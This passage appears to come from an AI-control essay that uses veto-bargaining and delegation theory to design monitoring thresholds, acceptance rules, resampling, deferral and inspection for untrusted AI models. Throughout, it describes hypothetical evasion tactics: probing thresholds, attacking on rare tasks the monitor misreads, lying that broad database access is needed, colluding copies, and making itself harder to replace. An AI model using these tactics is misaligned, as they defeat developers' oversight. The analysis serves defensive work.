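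It works because a "yes" groups together veto-holders who want a large change and those who would prefer a small change in the opposite direction, and all of them accept. On average, the veto-holder gains nothing from the deal, because her expected ideal is 33, which makes 67 no better for her than 0.

The proposer gains most from a study when it expects strong disagreement. If the veto-holder already leans far enough toward the proposer's position, the proposer does better to provide no information. If the proposer uses the best study, offering a menu as well adds nothing. These results depend on preferences based on squared distance, and Kim and colleagues show that with other preferences the best study may need more than two possible answers.

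The proposer must also commit to reporting the result truthfully. If it learned the veto-holder's ideal privately and could say anything about it, it would always give the answer that made her accept more, so she would have no reason to listen. An untrusted model's assurance that an action is safe has the same weakness.

Verified test results are more informative, but they can still mislead the developer if the model chooses the tests. A report that a change "passed the security check" may be true but show only that the change passed an easy test. The developer should choose the tests itself and ask for detailed results as well as a pass or fail.

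### How much the veto-holder should reveal

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) considers a veto-holder who knows her ideal outcome and can prove facts about it. The basic reason to keep a limit secret is that if she reveals her ideal exactly, the proposer asks for the most she will accept, which leaves her no better off than the fallback would.

But revealing part of the information can help her. In the example with a limit from 0 to 100, suppose she can prove whether her limit is above or below 50. The proposer then asks for 25 if it is below and 50 if it is above. A veto-holder with a limit of 40 has an ideal of 20. Without the disclosure, she would face a demand of 50 and refuse it, but now she can accept 25, which is only 5 from her ideal. Veto-holders with limits above 50 face the same demand as before, so they are no worse off.

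Ali and colleagues prove a much more general result. The veto-holder's voluntary disclosures can produce, at least approximately, any average payoffs that an outsider could arrange if the outsider knew her ideal and decided what the proposer learned about it. But they may also lead to a worse outcome, including one in which she reveals everything and gains nothing.

In these models, both sides can gain from disclosure because the veto-holder wants some of what the proposer offers, whereas a developer wants no amount of an attack. In the example above, proving whether the limit is above or below 50 raises the average amount that passes from 25 to 31.25. The developer may welcome that increase if the amount is useful access, but is worse off if it is harm. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger against an attacker than in ordinary bargaining.

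### Secret thresholds and random thresholds

A developer can keep the model uncertain about what will be refused by hiding a fixed threshold or by drawing a new one at random for each action. A random threshold can work even if the developer publishes the odds, as long as the model cannot predict the next draw.

Studies of classifiers that face attackers support randomising the defence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models a defender that compares the attacker's potential reward with a threshold, and finds that in most cases the defender should pick the threshold at random from a range. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also concludes that randomisation is necessary against an adversary, but adds that good results depend on which set of classifiers the defender draws from. Both results are mathematical, so they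 do not show how an AI model would respond.

A small example shows how a random threshold can help. Suppose an attack that scores 0.50 does 50 units of harm, one that scores 0.60 does 60, and so on. If the model knows that the threshold is 0.60, it does 60 units of harm with no risk. Now suppose the developer draws a threshold of 0.50, 0.60 or 0.70 with equal odds:

| Attack's score | Chance it passes | Expected harm |
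|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 50 |
| 0.60 | 67% | 40 |
| 0.70 | 33% | 23 |

A model that selects attacks to maximize harm now chooses the attack that scores 0.50, as it would if the threshold were fixed at 0.50, but the random threshold causes fewer false alarms. If 400 of 10,000 honest actions score above 0.50, 200 above 0.60 and 100 above 0.70, the random threshold flags 233 on average, while a fixed threshold of 0.50 flags 400.

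The random threshold still flags 33 more honest actions than a fixed threshold of 0.60, and the model can still do 50 units of harm without risk. Randomising can also backfire if larger attacks do disproportionate harm. If an attack that scores 0.70 did 300 units of harm, a one-in-three chance of success would give the model an expected 100 units, more than the 50 it can do without risk, so it would attempt the attack. A fixed threshold of 0.60 would always stop that attack. For actions that could do severe or irreversible damage, the developer should keep a strict upper limit that no random draw can raise.

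### The costs of hiding the rule

Honest users and models also need to know the rules. An agent that doesn't know the monitor rejects commands that delete whole folders may propose one and lose its work, when it could have deleted only the files it needed to.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the increase in a classifier's errors when its owner hides the rule. In the model, people can raise their scores somewhat to pass. If they think the threshold is lower than it is, some make too little effort and fail. This keeps out unqualified people who would have passed had they known the rule, but also excludes qualified people who could have met the threshold. The paper identifies conditions under which the second effect is larger, so secrecy makes the classifier less accurate overall.

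A fixed threshold may also not stay secret for long, because each decision reveals something about it. If the limit is between 0 and 100 and the proposer can make repeated offers, seven offers can locate it to within one unit, provided each is at the midpoint of the remaining range. An untrusted model could do this with honest requests that nobody would punish. Staff can also leak the threshold, and like the EPA's monitoring calendar, it may have to be shared with people who have their own reasons to use it.

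Drawing a new random threshold for each action works better, because past decisions do not reveal the next threshold. But a model can still learn the bottom of the range, below which every action passes, and that is all it needs to know in the example above.

Finally, secret thresholds make developers less accountable. Outsiders cannot judge whether a threshold is too lenient if they don't know what it is, and a developer could quietly relax it when the work is urgent. The problem with random thresholds is that two people can make identical requests and get different answers. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that randomised classifiers can be harder to game than fixed ones, but notes that existing regulations may limit their use in some areas.

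A developer can reduce this conflict by publishing the odds and keeping only the individual draws secret. It can record each draw before the monitor scores the action and give the records to an independent auditor. The auditor can check that the draws match the published odds and that nobody changed a threshold to let urgent work through.

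## What acceptance rule protects a veto-holder that cannot see the alternatives?

The proposer may not know what will pass, and the veto-holder sees only the proposal, not the options the proposer considered and left out. If an agent asks for access to the whole customer database to fix an invoicing program, the developer can judge that request but cannot tell whether the agent had also found a fix that needed only one month's invoices.

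Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, analysed this problem after starting from a question in competition policy. Suppose a regulator wants the largest total gain for companies and consumers together, and a firm can choose between two mergers:

| Merger | Gain to the firm | Gain to consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| South | 6 | 5 | 11 |

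If the regulator approves any merger with a positive total, the firm proposes North, which has a total of 8. If the regulator approves only mergers that do not hurt consumers, the firm has to propose South, which has a total of 11. The regulator therefore does better with a stricter test than its own goal implies. But if North is the only possible merger, the stricter test blocks a gain of 8.

In the general model, the proposer has an uncertain number of projects and can carry out only one. The veto-holder announces in advance which projects it will accept, and the proposer picks its favourite among those. The veto-holder can verify what the chosen project is worth to each side, but never learns what else was available and cannot pay for a better proposal.

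Asking the proposer to list its alternatives does not help if the veto-holder can check only the project that goes ahead, because the proposer will list whatever gets its favourite accepted. If the veto-holder could check every project and knew there were exactly two, it could demand to see both and choose between them. Armstrong and Vickers find this implausible because the veto-holder is usually unsure how many projects there are, and the proposer may be able to invent an extra one. An AI model can do this in seconds by writing a deliberately poor alternative.

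### Two projects and three rules

Suppose project A is worth 4 to the veto-holder and 10 to the proposer, and is always available. Project B is worth 10 to the veto-holder and 7 to the proposer, and is available 70% of the time. A refusal gives both sides 0. The veto-holder could use one of three rules:

- **Accept anything.** The proposer always proposes A, and the veto-holder gets 4.
- **Accept only B.** The veto-holder gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.
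- **Accept B always, and A with probability 0.7.** Proposing A is now worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the proposer, the same as B. If it proposes B when indifferent, the veto-holder gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 4 = 7.84.

A veto-holder that could see both projects and choose for itself would get 8.2. The best rule depends on how often B is available:

| B available | Accept anything | Accept only B | Accept A with probability 0.7 |
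|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 3.52 |
| 30% | 4 | 3 | 4.96 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 7.84 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 9.28 |

Accepting only B beats accepting anything if B is available more than 40% of the time, and it beats accepting at random if B is available more than about 17% of the time. A developer should therefore refuse broad requests only if it has reason to think that narrower solutions often exist.

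*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a blog post inspired by Armstrong and Vickers's work, has a similar example in which B is worth ten times as much to the veto-holder as A. The veto-holder averages 70 if it never accepts A and only slightly more, 71.5, if it accepts A half the time. Most of the benefit comes from no longer always accepting A.

### Why refusing a worthwhile project can pay

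Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the proposer sometimes has a choice of projects, the veto-holder should refuse some that would benefit it. The veto-holder loses very little by refusing a project that is barely better than nothing, even if the proposer has no alternative. If the proposer does have another acceptable project, it will propose that one instead, which will probably be worth clearly more to the veto-holder.

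The bar should also be higher for projects that benefit the proposer more. If the veto-holder refuses the proposer's favourite, the proposer may have many less favoured projects to fall back on, but it has few if the refused project was one it hardly wanted.

In one case, the best rule has a simple formula. Suppose the proposer's gain *u* from a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the veto-holder's gain *v* anything from −1 to 1, independently of *u*. The number of projects varies at random around an average of *μ* (a Poisson distribution), and the veto-holder cares only about its own gain. It should then accept a project if:

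*v* ≥ *μu* / (4 + *μu*)

| Proposer's gain | Bar with 2 projects on average | With 10 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

With 50 projects available on average, the veto-holder should refuse a project worth 0.9 to it if the proposer would gain 1. A capable AI model can usually think of many ways to do a task, which favors a strict acceptance rule.

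The veto-holder can be more lenient if projects that are good for the proposer tend to be good for the veto-holder too. It also has reason to be lenient if finding projects takes effort, because a strict rule makes the proposer search less. Armstrong and Vickers show that a veto-holder may then even accept some projects that harm it, to keep the search worthwhile for the proposer.

### Making the refusal credible

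In the example with A and B, B is unavailable 30% of the time. The proposer can then offer only A, and a veto-holder that refuses it gets 0 instead of 4. The veto-holder will be tempted to make an exception. But the strict rule works only if the veto-holder commits to it, because a proposer that expects an exception will propose A every time and claim that B is unavailable, which returns the veto-holder to an average of 4.

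A developer faces the same temptation when an agent reports, just before a deadline, that nothing less than full database access will work. If developers usually grant the access, an untrusted model has a reason to make this claim when it is false.

Random acceptance also requires commitment, and it is more fragile in other ways. At a probability of 0.7, the proposer is indifferent between A and B, and if it chooses A, the veto-holder's average falls to 2.8. Lowering the probability to 0.69 gives the proposer a reason to prefer B and still gives the veto-holder an average of 7.83. But this relies on B being worth 7 to the proposer. If B is worth only 6, the proposer prefers a 69% chance of 10 and always proposes A, so the veto-holder averages 2.76.

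The proposer must also be unable to make another proposal after a refusal. If it can propose B once the veto-holder has refused A, it will try A first, since this gives it 9.1 on average when B is available. The veto-holder's average then drops from 7.84 to 4.9. Armstrong and Vickers show that fixed rules are always at least as good as random ones when the proposer can still propose its alternatives after a refusal.

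Accepting only B avoids these problems as long as the proposer prefers B to nothing. A developer that does not know an untrusted model's aims cannot calculate the right probability for A, so the fixed rule is usually safer.

*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) looks for a rule that works without any estimate of which projects are likely to exist. The best rule minimises the veto-holder's worst-case regret, the gap between what it would get from the best available project and what it actually gets. Under this rule, the veto-holder always approves projects that are worth enough to it, and approves the rest with a probability that falls as the proposer's gain rises. This might help explain why American firms demand returns on investment well above their cost of capital.

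Guo and Shmaya also find that letting the proposer submit several projects significantly lowers the worst-case regret, and that two are enough. The veto-holder can then sometimes choose the second project when it would otherwise have refused. The rule still requires the veto-holder to know what each project is worth to the proposer.

### A threshold that secures half

Finding the best rule can be complicated, but a simple threshold rule carries a guarantee. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) prove that a veto-holder that accepts only options whose value to it meets a suitable threshold will get, on average, at least half of what it would get by examining the same number of options itself and taking the best. This holds however far apart the two sides' interests are.

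The proof uses a result known as a prophet inequality. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and must take or leave each before seeing the next. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the best. In 1984, Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that a proposer facing a threshold makes the same choice as this gambler. If the options are ordered from the proposer's favourite to its least favourite, both pick the first one that clears the threshold.

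To see why the threshold secures half, set the threshold *θ* to the median value of the best option, so the best option exceeds *θ* half the time. Let *eᵢ* be the average amount by which option *i* exceeds *θ*, counting shortfalls as 0.

1. The best option is never worth more than *θ* plus the sum of all the excesses. The average value of the best option is therefore at most *θ* + Σ*eᵢ*.
2. Half the time, at least one option clears the threshold. The proposer submits one that does, and the veto-holder gets at least *θ*. This contributes *θ*/2 to its average.
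3. For any option *i*, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others clears the threshold. If *i* does, the proposer has to submit it, and the veto-holder gets its excess too. Over all options, this contributes at least Σ*eᵢ*/2.
4. The veto-holder's average is therefore at least (*θ* + Σ*eᵢ*)/2, which is at least half the average value of the best option.

If the best option can be worth exactly *θ*, the veto-holder may also need to choose carefully whether to accept options worth *θ*.

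In the example with A and B, the best available project is worth 8.2 on average, so the guarantee is half that, 4.1. Accepting any project yields 4, just below the guarantee. Applying the theorem's threshold of 10 means accepting only B, which yields 7, or 85% of the maximum.

No acceptance rule can guarantee the veto-holder more than half of what it would get by searching alone in every case. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) gives an example with a safe option that is always worth 1 and a long shot that has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. A veto-holder searching alone would get 1.99 on average. If the proposer prefers the safe option, the veto-holder averages only 1, whether its rule allows both options or only the long shot.

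Random acceptance can help the veto-holder if the proposer values the long shot enough. Suppose the proposer values the safe option at 1 and a successful long shot at 0.99. If the veto-holder accepts the safe option only 98% of the time, the proposer will submit the long shot whenever it would succeed, and the veto-holder gets 1.97 on average. If the long shot is worth nothing to the proposer, no random rule gets the veto-holder more than 1 on average.

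The veto-holder can get a higher guarantee if the proposer's preferences are unrelated to its own. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, under some technical conditions, a threshold then guarantees about 63%. If the veto-holder can also see the proposer's gain and there are many options, a threshold that rises with that gain guarantees close to 74.5%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The veto-holder needs to know how likely options of different values are and how many the proposer examined, but not what the proposer wants. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. For five options, the theorem's threshold is about 87. If the proposer examined only one, that option clears the threshold 13% of the time, and the veto-holder gets 12 on average, which is only 24% of the 50 it would average by always accepting.

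A developer may not know how hard an untrusted model has searched. The options must also be independent, so that knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the others. Independence is doubtful when one model generates all the options, because a misunderstanding of the task could spoil every one.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that options are worth at least 0 to the veto-holder. This assumption matters only when the veto-holder cannot recognise a bad option, because otherwise it can refuse the option and get 0.

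### A hostile proposer

The proof does not depend on which acceptable option the proposer prefers, so it also covers a proposer that wants the opposite of what the veto-holder wants. Bechtel and Dughmi describe this case, in which the proposer always submits the acceptable option that is worst for the veto-holder.

Take five options worth 0 to 100 again. A veto-holder that searched alone would get 83.3 on average. The table compares a hostile proposer with one whose preferences are unrelated to the veto-holder's:

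| Threshold | Average with unrelated preferences | Average with a hostile proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| 65 | 72.9 | 68.8 |
| 87 | 46.9 | 46.6 |
| 95 | 22.1 | 22.0 |

Without a threshold, the veto-holder loses 33.3 because the proposer is hostile. It loses 4.1 at a threshold of 65 and almost nothing at 87, where every acceptable option is about equally good. But against a hostile proposer, the veto-holder gets only 56% of the maximum at 87, the theorem's threshold, compared with 83% at 65. The median is a safe choice for any set of odds, but a veto-holder that knows the odds can often do better.

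A hostile proposer could still submit nothing. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by assuming that the proposer gains something from every accepted item. Its guarantee then holds even if the proposer breaks every tie against the veto-holder. The assumption fails for a model that would rather do no work than useful work. With such a model, the developer loses the work, but this is easier to notice than an attack.

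Abdi and colleagues also extend the guarantee to many cases in which the proposer submits several items at once, as an agent does when it bundles changes to a program. In their example, the proposer can combine any two of three items. Two safe items are worth 1 each to the veto-holder, and the risky third item is worth 12 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The proposer prefers the safe items, so if the veto-holder accepts any pair, it gets 2. If the veto-holder allows at most one safe item, the proposer adds the risky item whenever it is worth 12, and the veto-holder's average rises to 4, where the maximum possible average is 4.75.

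### When the veto-holder misreads the proposal

All these results require the veto-holder to see what a proposal is worth. Bechtel and Dughmi defend this assumption by noting that many proposals come with easily checked proof, such as a job applicant's CV. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) assumes that the proposer cannot make a project look more profitable for the veto-holder than it is. An untrusted model that proposes an attack disguised as ordinary work violates this assumption.

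We can add a project C to the example that looks worth 10 to the veto-holder but is actually worth −50. C is worth 20 to the proposer. A threshold of 10 admits both B and C. If C is always available, the proposer always submits it, and the veto-holder's average falls from 7 to −50.

Raising the threshold above 10 stops C but also stops B, so the veto-holder gets nothing. If C looks worth 12, a threshold of 11 is worse, because it refuses every B and accepts every C. Random acceptance does not separate B from C either, because the proposer still prefers C if the veto-holder accepts half of everything that looks worth 10.

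Small errors do much less damage. If the veto-holder never understates a project's value and overstates it by at most 2, a threshold on the apparent value still guarantees at least half the maximum, minus 2. The error for C is 60, which makes the guarantee useless.

C can make the threshold a net loss even if it is rarely available. If C is available on a share *c* of tasks, the threshold yields 7(1 − *c*) − 50*c* on average, which is negative once *c* exceeds about 12%. If the loss from C is 5,000 rather than 50, the average turns negative once *c* exceeds about 0.14%, or one task in 715. Since a monitor's errors differ between occasions, a proposer that can recognise the rare task where C is available only needs to behave well until that task comes.

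A stricter threshold can therefore remove most of the proposer's advantage from biased choice among options the veto-holder reads correctly, but not its advantage from options the veto-holder misreads. A threshold on suspicion scores does not solve even the first problem, because a request for the whole customer database may score low and still be a poor choice. To discourage such requests, the developer needs a rule based on whether the access is broader than the task requires.

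To guard against misread options, the developer can base its rule on something it can verify, such as an action's permissions. Suppose C always needs permission to change files, while half of the B projects only need to read them. Accepting only read-only projects yields 3.5 on average and excludes C. This gives up half the value of the B projects, but it is better than the threshold if C is available on more than about 6% of tasks, or on more than 0.07% if C causes a loss of 5,000. The developer has to enforce the read-only limit, but it does not have to recognise C.

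## Does it help to ask again or to hand the decision to someone trusted?

A developer that doubts a proposal has options besides accepting it or losing the work. It can resample, by asking the same model for another proposal, or defer to a trusted model or person. Resampling gives the proposer another move in the setter game. Deferral either improves the fallback or lets the veto-holder find out what the proposal contains.

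### Repeated demands on a veto-holder who does not wait

Take again a veto-holder whose limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A proposer with one demand asks for 50 and gets 25 on average. If it can try again after every refusal at no cost, it can ask for 100, then 99, and so on until she accepts. It then gets her exact limit, 50 on average, as if it had known the limit from the start. Even a few extra tries bring much of this gain:

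| Demands allowed | Best demands | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 67, then 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 75, 50, 25 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 91, 82, … 9 | 45 |
| Unlimited | Every amount from 100 down | 50 |

This veto-holder accepts the first demand within her limit, and so does a monitor with a fixed threshold. Retries also help a proposer whose attacks the monitor sometimes misclassifies. If each attempt independently has a 4.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 37%. A developer that tells a blocked agent to try a different approach, as Claude Code's auto mode does, should limit the number of tries or treat repeated blocks as evidence against the agent.

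### How waiting erodes the proposer's power

A veto-holder can do better by refusing an acceptable demand and waiting for a smaller one. President Barack Obama once vetoed a bill with a message that he would sign it if Congress addressed his concerns and sent it back.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) analyses this situation with no limit on the number of offers. The proposer does not know the veto-holder's ideal and cannot commit to its future offers, and both sides are patient. In one equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side can improve on by changing only its own), the proposer starts with a large demand. Each refusal suggests that the veto-holder's ideal is lower than the proposer had hoped, so it asks for less. The veto-holder expects this and refuses offers until the demand is close to her ideal.

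Economists call this pattern skimming and see it when sellers cannot commit to a price. Patient buyers who expect a seller to keep cutting the price refuse to pay much now.

In the example with limits from 0 to 100, the veto-holder's ideal is half her limit. A patient veto-holder ends up with roughly her ideal, so the proposer gets about 25 on average, compared with 50 from a veto-holder who does not wait. Under the paper's assumptions, this is true in every equilibrium of the example, and the proposer would get the same from a single demand. The patient veto-holder does about as well as she would if the proposer let her choose from a menu.

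### How a proposer can keep its power

Waiting does not always work, because a proposer can make its later demands credible by starting with a small one. Suppose the proposer wants 100 and the veto-holder's ideal is either 40 or 75. If her ideal is 40, she accepts anything up to 80. If it is 75, she would accept 100 but prefers 80.

If the proposer starts at 100 and the veto-holder refuses, the proposer has an incentive to propose 80 next, which she accepts whichever of the two ideals she has. A veto-holder with an ideal of 75 therefore refuses 100 and waits for the lower proposal, and the proposer gets about 80.

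Now suppose the proposer first offers slightly less than 50. A veto-holder with an ideal of 40 accepts, because she expects only demands of 100 afterwards. A veto-holder with an ideal of 75 refuses, since 100 is slightly closer to her ideal. Her refusal reveals that her ideal is 75, so the proposer can ask for 100 and has no reason to lower its demand. If an ideal of 75 has a probability of 75%, the proposer can expect:

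0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 100 = 87.5

This beats 80 whenever the higher ideal has a probability above 60%. Ali and colleagues call the method leapfrogging. A seller can't use it, because every buyer prefers a low price and would accept the first offer.

Their main theorem covers a whole range of possible ideals. Under certain conditions on preferences and odds, there is an equilibrium in which a patient proposer gets almost as much as if it could commit to all its offers in advance. But skimming can also be an equilibrium under the same conditions. For example, suppose the ideal again lies between 0 and 50, but its likelihood is proportional to its size, so 40 is twice as likely as 20. The proposer averages about 38 with leapfrogging and 33 with skimming. A single demand of 58 also earns it 38, so the right to make more offers can leave the proposer worse off if skimming results.

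Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects, and Ali and colleagues interpret this as a matter of norms. A developer that always gives in after the third request sets a norm that favours the proposer.

Leapfrogging could plausibly occur in requests for access. An agent could first offer to work with one month's invoices. If the developer refuses because the task needs more, the refusal reveals how much the developer needs the work, and the agent can then insist on the whole database. The theory also assumes that both sides are patient, but waiting does more harm when a task is urgent. To get the benefit of waiting without holding out against a deadline, a developer could require several proposals before considering any of them.

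### Approving one step at a time

An agent often keeps making proposals after one is accepted, and each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) study this in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, using a group that votes by majority. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the agenda setter proposes an alternative to the current policy, and the winner of the vote becomes the current policy for the next round. The setter can adapt each proposal to the latest result, which Ali and colleagues call real-time agenda control.

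In their example, there are four policies. The setter likes *w* best, then *x*, *y* and *z*. One possible set of voters is:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* |
| 2 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
| 3 | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* |

All three voters prefer *z* to *w*. But if the policy starts at *z* and there are three rounds, the setter can propose *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and win every vote.

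The voters do not lose because they are short-sighted. We can see this by working backwards:

1. In the last round, the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that can beat the current one. From *x* that is *w*, and from *y* it is *x*.
2. In round 2, the current policy is *y*. If the voters accept *x*, they will end with *w*. If they refuse, they will end with *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept.
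3. In round 1, accepting *y* leads to *w*. Refusing keeps *z* with two rounds to go, which leads through *y* to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 again prefer *w* and accept.

A choice is called manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. In general, with enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite from any starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable.

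Ali and colleagues find that this condition almost always holds in a standard model where voters care about three or more separate issues, so a setter can gain by adding an issue to a simple decision. It also holds when the group is dividing money, where three rounds are enough under any rule that requires at most a two-thirds majority. It usually fails on a single issue, because no majority will move from the median voter's ideal towards the setter's.

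The result does not apply to a single veto-holder who looks ahead and has a consistent ranking. She can refuse every change and keep the original policy, so she never ends up worse off than at the start. But if a developer replaces a single monitor with a majority vote among several that have different priorities, or has a different reviewer judge each step, a series of changes could win approval at every stage and still leave everyone worse off.

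One safeguard is to compare the final state with the original one, as well as each step with the previous one. In the example, *w* would lose a final vote against *z*, and only *y* could win one. This safeguard works only if the setter cannot start another series afterwards. The developer could also give one trusted party a veto over the whole series.

In other models where negotiations can go on indefinitely, the setter has much less power because voters can always reconsider. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter gains from a fixed deadline and would benefit from inventing an excuse for one. Developers therefore have reason to be wary when an agent announces that there is time for only a few more changes.

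### Two proposals from the same agent

The veto-holder can ask for two proposals at the start instead of asking again after a refusal. Guo and Shmaya, whose rule minimises worst-case regret, show how much a second proposal can help when a project may be worth nothing to one side.

Suppose the proposer has a favourite project, worth 10 to itself and 5 to the veto-holder. It may also have a second one, worth nothing to itself and 10 to the veto-holder. If it can submit only one, the veto-holder faces a regret of 5 whatever fixed rule it chooses:

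- If it accepts the favourite, it loses 5 whenever the second project was available.
- If it refuses the favourite, it loses 5 whenever nothing else was available.

Random acceptance does not help, because any chance of getting the favourite accepted is worth more to the proposer than the second project.

With two proposals allowed, the veto-holder can accept the favourite with probability one half if it arrives alone, and choose each project with probability one half if both arrive. The proposer's expected payoff is 5 either way, so it loses nothing by including the second project. The veto-holder expects 2.5 out of a possible 5 when only the favourite exists, and 7.5 out of a possible 10 when both do, so its worst-case regret falls from 5 to 2.5.

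The veto-holder has to follow the random draw, even though it can see the better project and would prefer it. If it always took the better one, the proposer would go back to submitting only its favourite. A developer cannot use this rule where the agent's favourite might be an attack, because the developer would have to approve the attack half the time. The model assumes that every project is worth at least 0 to the veto-holder, so this problem does not arise there.

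Allowing two proposals also doesn't help the veto-holder in the earlier example, where A is worth 4 to the veto-holder and 10 to the proposer, and B is worth 10 to the veto-holder and 7 to the proposer but is available only 70% of the time. With one agent, the veto-holder can still average at most 7.84.

### Why the author of the second proposal matters

Now suppose a second agent also always has A and has B 70% of the time, independently of the first. The veto-holder accepts whichever proposal is worth more to it, and only the agent that made that proposal gains anything.

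An agent that has B should offer it. If the other agent offers A, offering B wins 7, while offering A wins 10 only half the time. If the other agent offers B, offering A wins nothing. Both agents therefore offer B when they can. At least one has it 91% of the time, so the veto-holder averages:

0.91 × 10 + 0.09 × 4 = 9.46

It could not do better even if it saw every project itself.

If the two agents share an aim, each gains 10 when the veto-holder takes A, whoever proposed it. Both then propose A, and the veto-holder gets 4, the same as with one agent. The agents do not need to communicate, since each can work out that the other will propose A.

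A trusted model can supply the second proposal instead. Suppose it is less capable and finds B only 40% of the time, but always offers it when it does. An untrusted model that cares only about the result will still offer A and hope that the trusted model has found nothing better. The averages are:

| Source of the second proposal | Veto-holder's average |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| An agent with the same aim | 4 |
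| A weaker trusted model | 6.4 |
| An independent rival | 9.46 |

Copies of one model are more likely to cooperate than compete, because they start with the same tendencies. They might compete if each wants the developer to pick its own proposal, for instance to get credit for its work. But copies that all want access to the customer database will be satisfied when any of them gets it. Copies may also overlook the same options.

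Resampling from the same model has a similar weakness against attack selection. If a model attacks at random 1% of the time, two proposals for the same task will both be attacks on only one task in 10,000. But if it attacks whenever it recognises a kind of task that makes up 1% of the total, both proposals will be attacks on one task in 100, because the second proposal for those tasks is never an honest alternative.

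A developer that isn't sure whether two agents share an aim can make them compete and accept only B. Agents then offer B when they have it, whether or not they share an aim, and the developer averages 9.1 as long as they find B independently. Accepting only B lowers the average by 0.36 if the agents are rivals and raises it by 5.1 if they share an aim, so it is better when the chance of a shared aim is above about 7%.

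*Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises research on competing agents when only the chosen one gains. If the agents are alike and know each other's options, some rules guarantee the veto-holder a fixed share of the best result, even if the veto-holder does not know the odds of different options. If the agents have similar sets of options, that share approaches 100% as the number of agents grows. In the example, five independent rivals would bring the average to 9.99 out of 10. But the benefit depends heavily on how alike the agents are and what they know.

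Competition also favors whichever proposal looks best, so a disguised attack that looks worth 12 will beat an honest proposal worth 10. The developer can reduce this risk by taking the trusted model's proposal unless the untrusted model's looks better by a clear margin, but an attack that looks good enough will still win.

### Trusted work as a better fallback

The trusted model can also do the job itself after a refusal. This raises the fallback, which limits what a setter can demand.

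In the earlier example, an attack would do $99,000 of damage and a refusal would lose $1,000 of work, so overseers should accept a risk of attack of up to 1%. If a trusted model can deliver 80% of the work's value, a refusal loses only $200, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.2%. If a deadline raises the value of the work to $11,000, the acceptable risk is 10% without the trusted model and 2.2% with it, provided the trusted model can finish in time.

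The threshold can also be stricter when each refusal loses less value. Suppose each of 10,000 honest actions is a separate task and 700 of them score above 0.40. Blocking those 700 loses all of their value, while handing them to a trusted model that delivers 80% of the value loses the equivalent of 140 tasks and takes no reviewers' time.

However, the 80% is an average. The trusted model might deliver 84% of the value on 95% of tasks and nothing on the other 5%. On that 5%, a refusal still loses the full $1,000, so the acceptable risk is back at 1%. An untrusted model that chooses when to attack would wait for those tasks. Developers therefore need to know which tasks the trusted model cannot do and plan another fallback for them, such as a person on call or a delay that the customer has agreed to in advance.

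The untrusted model may also affect how easily it can be replaced. If it writes code that the trusted model cannot follow, the trusted model becomes a worse fallback with each task the untrusted model completes. Requiring code that the trusted model can maintain would reduce efficiency somewhat but limit the harm from refusals.

### Paying to verify

In the other form of deferral, the developer has a trusted person or model examine the proposal closely before deciding. These checks stop the attacks they find and may deter others.

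The break-even rule for inspections applies here too. If checks always find an attack, they deter a proposer when the chance of a check is at least *g* / (*g* + *L*), where *g* is the proposer's gain from an undetected attack and *L* is its penalty for getting caught. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, a 10% chance is enough.

If developers check only the actions with the highest suspicion scores, no penalty can deter a proposer that can tell its attack will score low, because that attack has no chance of being checked. Developers still have good reason to check the highest-scoring actions, since those are the most likely to be harmful.

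To see how many random checks are needed, let *r* be the chance, as the proposer judges it, that its attack will score above the threshold and receive a certain check. If the developer also checks a share *q* of the actions below the threshold at random, the total chance of a check is *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*. With a required chance of 10%:

| Chance of a high score, *r* | Random checks needed below the threshold |
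|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 4% | 6.25% |
| 10% or more | None |

The developer may therefore not need random checks to deter a proposer that knows little about its score. But if the proposer selects its attacks, it will choose occasions where *r* is close to zero, so the developer has to plan for the full 10%.

This requires many extra checks. With 10,000 honest actions, checking the 2% with the highest scores takes 200 checks, and checking 10% of the other 9,800 takes 980 more, for a total of 1,180. Raising the penalty from 90 to 990 would lower the required rate to 1% and the number of random checks to 98, but a developer may have no way to impose such a penalty on a model.

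### What costly inspection can secure

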